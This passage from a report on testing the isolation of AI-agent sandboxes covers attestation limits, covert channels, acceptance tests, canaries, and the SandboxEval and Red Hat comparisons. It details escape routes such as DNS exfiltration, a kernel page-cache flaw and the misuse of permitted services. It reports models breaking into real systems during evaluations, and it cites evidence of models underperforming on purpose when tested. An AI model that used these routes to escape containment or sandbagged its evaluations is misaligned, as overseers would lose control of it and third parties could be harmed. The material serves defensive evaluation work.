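| Part spent on local work, excluding the AI model and remote tools | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |

With the outside log switched on, the average task took 95.0 seconds. Most of the extra time came from waiting about a quarter of a second for the log before opening each connection. Data moved between the agent and the supervisor at less than half the normal speed, but this had little effect on tasks spent mostly waiting for the model.

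The designers measured the prototype's speed but did not have agents try to break out of it. Their security argument depends on the design and on the correctness of everything they trust, including the supervisor's virtual machine, which has a complete Linux kernel. The agent can reach only a small part of it, through the two devices, but a flaw in either device's code could give the agent control of the supervisor.

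Airlock also does not close every route through the host. The host must occasionally handle an access by the agent's virtual machine to an emulated register. The agent could encode data in the values or timing of these accesses, and a compromised host could send that data out through its own network connection. The processor's shared caches are another possible channel.

Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of a permitted service, which is the limitation that matters most for the incidents of 2026. Its rules can restrict web requests by type as well as destination, so they could have allowed downloads from Artifactory and refused uploads. But if a permitted download request could exploit a flaw in Artifactory, the agents might still have reached the internet through it. Airlock would have logged their connections to Artifactory but not what they did after taking it over.

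The designers expect the idea to carry over to chips with Arm CCA, but moving it to TDX or SEV-SNP would need help from Intel or AMD. The design is promising, but nobody has tested it yet on the hardware it was made for.

### Which component claims attestation can reach

Attestation gives the strongest support to the claim about memory. If the developer's guest returns a valid SEV-SNP report whose digest matches examined software, the developer has good evidence that neither a neighbour nor the hypervisor can read `setup.sh` directly from memory. The evidence is weaker on a Milan chip, or if the verifier accepts reports from machines whose owner it can't identify.

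Remote attestation supports part of the claim that a cloud provider cannot access its customers' data. A provider's administrators should not be able to read a confidential virtual machine's memory by logging in to the host, but its technicians can still reach the circuit boards. Auditors can provide evidence about this physical access by checking the data centre's locks, cameras and entry records, which a signed attestation report does not cover.

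A customer can use an attestation report to check a few settings that affect timing leaks on shared hardware, such as whether hyperthreading is off. The report can't rule out such leaks, and AMD excludes side channels from SEV-SNP's guarantees. The hypervisor can also observe when a guest exits to it and how long the guest's operations take.

These attestation reports give almost no support to the claim about host software, because they leave out the hypervisor and VMM that have to contain the guest. That is a choice about what to measure, and it could change. AWS, for example, already uses a security chip to measure and validate its Nitro servers for its own purposes. If a provider gave customers signed measurements of its host software and listed every release in a public log, customers could check whether a server was running a reviewed version instead of having to assume that the running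 system matched the design document.

The claims about storage, the network and shared services depend on programs and settings that are usually outside the attested guest. Encrypting the disk and releasing its key only after a successful check protects `setup.sh` in storage, but not after the agent opens it. Airlock extends attestation to a file monitor and an egress filter, so a customer can check which filter is installed. Someone still has to judge whether the filter's rules are right, because a filter that blocked web traffic but not DNS would still produce a valid report.

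## What tests run inside a sandbox can show

Sending a DNS query from inside the sandbox is the quickest way to find out whether a filter lets DNS through. Customers can run tests like this in a rented environment without seeing the provider's design. Evaluators can run them before they put an AI model in the environment, and an agent can run some of them itself.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks that an environment meets its stated conditions before anyone relies on it. For a sandbox, most of the tests attempt something that the boundary should prevent. An operator preparing a sandbox might check:

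- *Files*: The operator puts a long random value in a marker file outside the sandbox, for instance in another task's folder. A program inside then searches everything it can read for that value.
- *Connections*: A program inside tries to contact an outside server by every method the operator can think of, including web requests, DNS, email and remote login.
- *Credentials*: A program searches the sandbox for passwords, keys and access tokens. It should find only those that the task needs.
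- *A missing boundary*: The operator deliberately switches off the filter or the container and starts a run. The run should stop with an error, because a system that carries on without its protection could pass all the other tests today and be wide open tomorrow.

A failed connection is evidence of a filter only if the connection would have succeeded without one. If the test program has the wrong address or lacks a software library, its connection will fail whether or not there is a filter. The operator should therefore run the same program on an unprotected machine and confirm that it connects.

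Markers are also useful during real work. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding random values, called canaries, in places an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in an agent's answer, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have. An answer without canaries is weaker evidence that the agent stayed within bounds, since an agent can read a file without repeating what it found.

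### Three checks in DreamBench-SWE

Singh (2026) used tests of this kind to protect DreamBench-SWE, a benchmark that measures whether coding agents can use what they learned in earlier sessions. In the last session of each task, the agent typically needs a detail it cannot guess, such as an arbitrary marker a reviewer once asked for. Hidden programs then score its work, so an agent that could read those programs or the reference solutions might pass without remembering anything.

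An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their task's folder, and that a second AI model, which processed their memories between sessions, could run from the folder that held the whole benchmark. Singh stopped using that run's results as evidence and moved both models into containers. The agent's container holds the task's files and a copy of the login details the agent needs to contact the hosted model. If the container is unavailable, the system records an isolation failure instead of running the agent unprotected.

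Singh then ran three tests, and all three passed. The scoring programs, reference solutions and task records were not visible from inside the agent's container, and neither model could read a planted marker file. Both models still worked, which rules out broken containers as the reason the tests passed.

Having only three tests matters less here than it would with a random sample, because a folder that is absent from a container will be absent every time the container starts with the same settings. The result depends on those settings staying the same, and Singh warns that someone who later attached a folder for debugging could expose the hidden files again.

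The tests covered only files. The container had an ordinary network connection because the agent had to contact its model, and the only restriction on the agent's own use of the network was an instruction in the prompt. Singh explicitly does not claim network isolation. In later runs, an agent might be able to download what the container hides, because the benchmark's public release includes the task records.

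Singh also scanned the results for signs that agents had seen hidden material. The scan raised some false alarms because its markers included short phrases, such as "1-based", that also appeared in text the agents were allowed to read. A long random marker would avoid this problem.

DreamBench-SWE's tests checked that a program inside the sandbox could not read files outside it. The example claim about `setup.sh` concerns the opposite direction, that files inside the sandbox cannot reach other systems. To test that claim, an operator would plant the marker in the sandbox and search for it in a neighbour's sandbox, on the package service and in the network traffic.

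### SandboxEval's 51 tests

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 tests for environments that run code from language models. They tried the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with limits on resources and a network policy that blocks almost all traffic.

| What the tests attempt | Tests | Result on Dyff |
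|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system, its folders and its files | 19 | Mostly succeeded, but sensors, other users and their processes were hidden |
| Change files, folders and permissions | 17 | Writing was possible only in two system folders, `/proc` and `/tmp` |
| Communicate with outside services | 8 | All denied |
| Exhaust resources, gain administrator rights or damage the system | 7 | All denied |

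The most useful finding was that code running on Dyff could read keys and network addresses in its environment variables, which programs use to receive some of their settings. Rabin and colleagues reviewed whether the code needed these keys and addresses. A test inside the sandbox can find a key, but the operator has to look up what it gives access to.

Raw counts were less helpful. The tests found 5,901 writable files, but that number overstates the risk because it includes files in `/proc`, which mainly describes the user's own running programs, and `/tmp`, which holds temporary files.

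Rabin and colleagues counted a test as "denied" if it hit a permission error or didn't return the expected result, so a faulty test could have counted as a success for the sandbox. However, the network tests had a good control, because the same attempts to communicate all succeeded on a researcher's laptop without a sandbox. The attempt to shut down the machine succeeded there too.

To avoid doing damage, the team replaced some dangerous actions with harmless ones, such as checking whether a program had permission to change a file instead of changing it. They acknowledge that the real action might have a different outcome. Inferring one network result from another is especially risky, since OpenAI's environment blocked web requests but not DNS.

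Dyff's network policy also permitted traffic to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. The communication tests targeted outside services, so their failure does not show what a program could reach through those internal addresses. The suite's developers list other limits: it does not cover every kind of attack, it is written only in Python, and they tried it on only one platform.

### Red Hat's comparison

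Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation and access rules against each other on a shared benchmark. In July 2026 the software company Red Hat published a small comparison of this kind, *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. It set up the same coding agent, with the same model and software, in three ways:

- in a microVM, using Red Hat's own product, with no filter on network traffic
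- in an ordinary container with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for restricting an agent's files, system calls and network connections
- in OpenShell inside a microVM

One attack tried to send the agent's environment variables to another server. The other used Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program with read-only access to a file alter the copy the kernel keeps in memory. Containers started from the same image can share that copy, so a change made in one container can appear in another.

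| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables to another server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file that another container uses | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

Red Hat tested the sandbox boundary by running the attack commands directly instead of waiting for a model to follow malicious instructions. A model's refusal to run them therefore could not have made a weak sandbox look strong.

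Red Hat also checked the results of both attacks from outside. For the first, a listening server recorded whatever arrived. For the second, Red Hat started a new container from the same image on the same machine and read a marker file there, because an altered file in the attacker's own container would not have shown that the change had reached another container.

The comparison supports using both kinds of protection, but its scope is narrow. Red Hat sells one of the products and does not report how many times it ran each attack. It explains that the microVM's way of sharing files left this exploit nothing to alter, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on the VMM itself. OpenShell blocked one forbidden destination, but Red Hat did not test whether an agent could misuse the permitted destination, the server running the model.

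### What 300 clean trials allow

Some failures happen only occasionally, for example when two programs start at the same moment, so an operator may repeat a test many times. The earlier formula for a clean incident record applies here too. If the operator notices every failure, n independent clean trials put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, at:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the use of this "rule of three" in medicine, where doctors need to estimate the risk of complications that no patient has yet had.

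| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 1,000 runs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 98 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

A 1% bound on the failure rate may be reassuring for a test run once a week, but a service that starts 1,000 sandboxes a day could still have ten failures daily.

The trials must again be independent, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that they must come from the conditions of actual use. If a fixed rule blocks a connection, trying the same connection 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. The result also does not cover new conditions. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a bound of 13.9% from 20 clean results and makes no guarantee about kinds of component it did not sample.

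A bound on how often random requests fail is of little use against an attacker who searches for a weakness. Suppose a package service can receive a million different requests, and one of them triggers a flaw. Three hundred requests chosen at random have a 0.03% chance of including it, so the operator will almost certainly see no failures and correctly conclude that random requests fail less than 1% of the time. An attacker who finds the flaw in the source code can send that request and succeed every time.

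Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts than random tests can. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for tests of AI models, and the same reasoning applies to sandboxes. If a team would break a weak sandbox 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, one failed attempt raises the odds that the sandbox is strong by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 random tests to get equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

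These percentages are invented, and a real operator would have to estimate them. One way is to give the testers sandboxes with known weaknesses, as escape benchmarks do, and count how many of the weaknesses they find. If they miss most of them, their failure to escape from the real sandbox is weak evidence that it is secure.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest another measure, which is to set a budget, such as $10,000, and have an agent attack the environment until the money runs out. They do not call this a guarantee, and a later model might achieve more for the same price. The test also depends on the agent trying to succeed, and Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

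### One escape is enough

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) states the basic difficulty: "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." The example claim covers every route out of the environment, so one confirmed case of `setup.sh` reaching another customer would refute it. A test that finds no such case does not rule out the routes that the testers did not try.

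Herley considers replacing the general aim of security with specific, observable goals. "A program in this sandbox cannot open a web connection to this server" is such a goal, and a test can show whether the sandbox meets it today. But an attacker may still get out by a method that none of the goals covers. A provider that publishes its list of tests, rather than only the number passed, at least lets outsiders look for what is missing.

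### What looks the same from inside

A program inside a sandbox usually cannot determine why its connection failed. A setting in its own guest or a filter on the host may have blocked the request, or the remote server may be off. The failure also does not show what lies behind the services the program can use, such as the internet connection behind OpenAI's package service.

A written assurance that a sandbox has no network access is no better evidence, because the people who wrote it may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. In the misconfigured evaluations that led to three real break-ins, Anthropic had told its models in a prompt that their environment was a simulation without internet access, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

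The appearance of a network doesn't settle whether it is real either, because a realistic exercise is supposed to resemble a real network. Fortune (2026) reports that one model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application before concluding that the system was not part of the exercise. The model then stopped, which limited the harm.

Watching agents is also a slow way to find an open connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and according to its statement quoted by Willison (2026), the break-ins involved six of them. A reviewer checking 300 of those runs at random would have had only about a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six. A test program that tried to contact the evaluator's own server could have revealed an open connection in one attempt, without accessing anyone else's system.

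### Adding a view from outside

The evaluator can learn more from such a test by recording it in several places. For example, the program inside the sandbox can send a request containing a random value to the evaluator's server, which should reply with a different random value, while the host records every packet (unit of network data) that leaves the guest.

| Program inside receives | Host's recording | Evaluator's server | Likely explanation |
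|---|---|---|---|
| An error | No packets | No request | Something in the guest blocked the request. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel may be able to remove the block. |
| An error | Packets leave the guest | No request | A filter outside the guest blocked the request. |
| An error | Packets leave the guest | Request arrives | Data can get out, even though the reply cannot get back. |
| A reply without the right value | Packets leave the guest | No request | A simulated network or another nearby system answered. |
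| The right value | Packets leave the guest | Request arrives | The connection works in both directions. |

From inside the sandbox, the first three rows look the same. The third is the most dangerous for `setup.sh`, because a program could send the file out in pieces while receiving only errors. This can happen with DNS if the sandbox's DNS server passes a query to the internet but a filter discards the answer. The evaluator can detect such a leak by running the DNS server for a domain it owns and looking for the random value in the queries that arrive.

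Another advantage of recording packets at the host is that an agent with full control of its guest cannot alter the recording. Encryption may hide the contents, but the recording still shows where the traffic went and how much there was. It does not show what a package service later sends onward, so the operator also needs to record that service's outgoing traffic. If the guest uses a network card directly, its packets may bypass the host's software, and the operator has to record them on the card or elsewhere in the network. None of these recordings would reveal a covert channel through the processor's cache.

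Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend monitoring an agent's files and tools from outside its environment. Monitoring files from outside can reveal things that a search from inside would miss, such as a snapshot the host has saved or a folder that a neighbour shares.

A configuration inventory can reveal routes that nobody has used or tested. It lists the folders attached to the sandbox, its network rules, the credentials inside it, and the services it can contact, along with what each service can reach. Singh recorded the exact folders and network policy for the reported run, and Dyff's developers publish its deployment settings with its source code. An operator should generate the inventory from the running machines, because a list copied from the design would repeat any mistake in it.

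The operator can then compare the inventory with the recordings. If a sandbox has sent traffic to an address that nothing in the inventory accounts for, either the inventory is incomplete or a control has failed, and the operator knows which connection to investigate before starting the next run.
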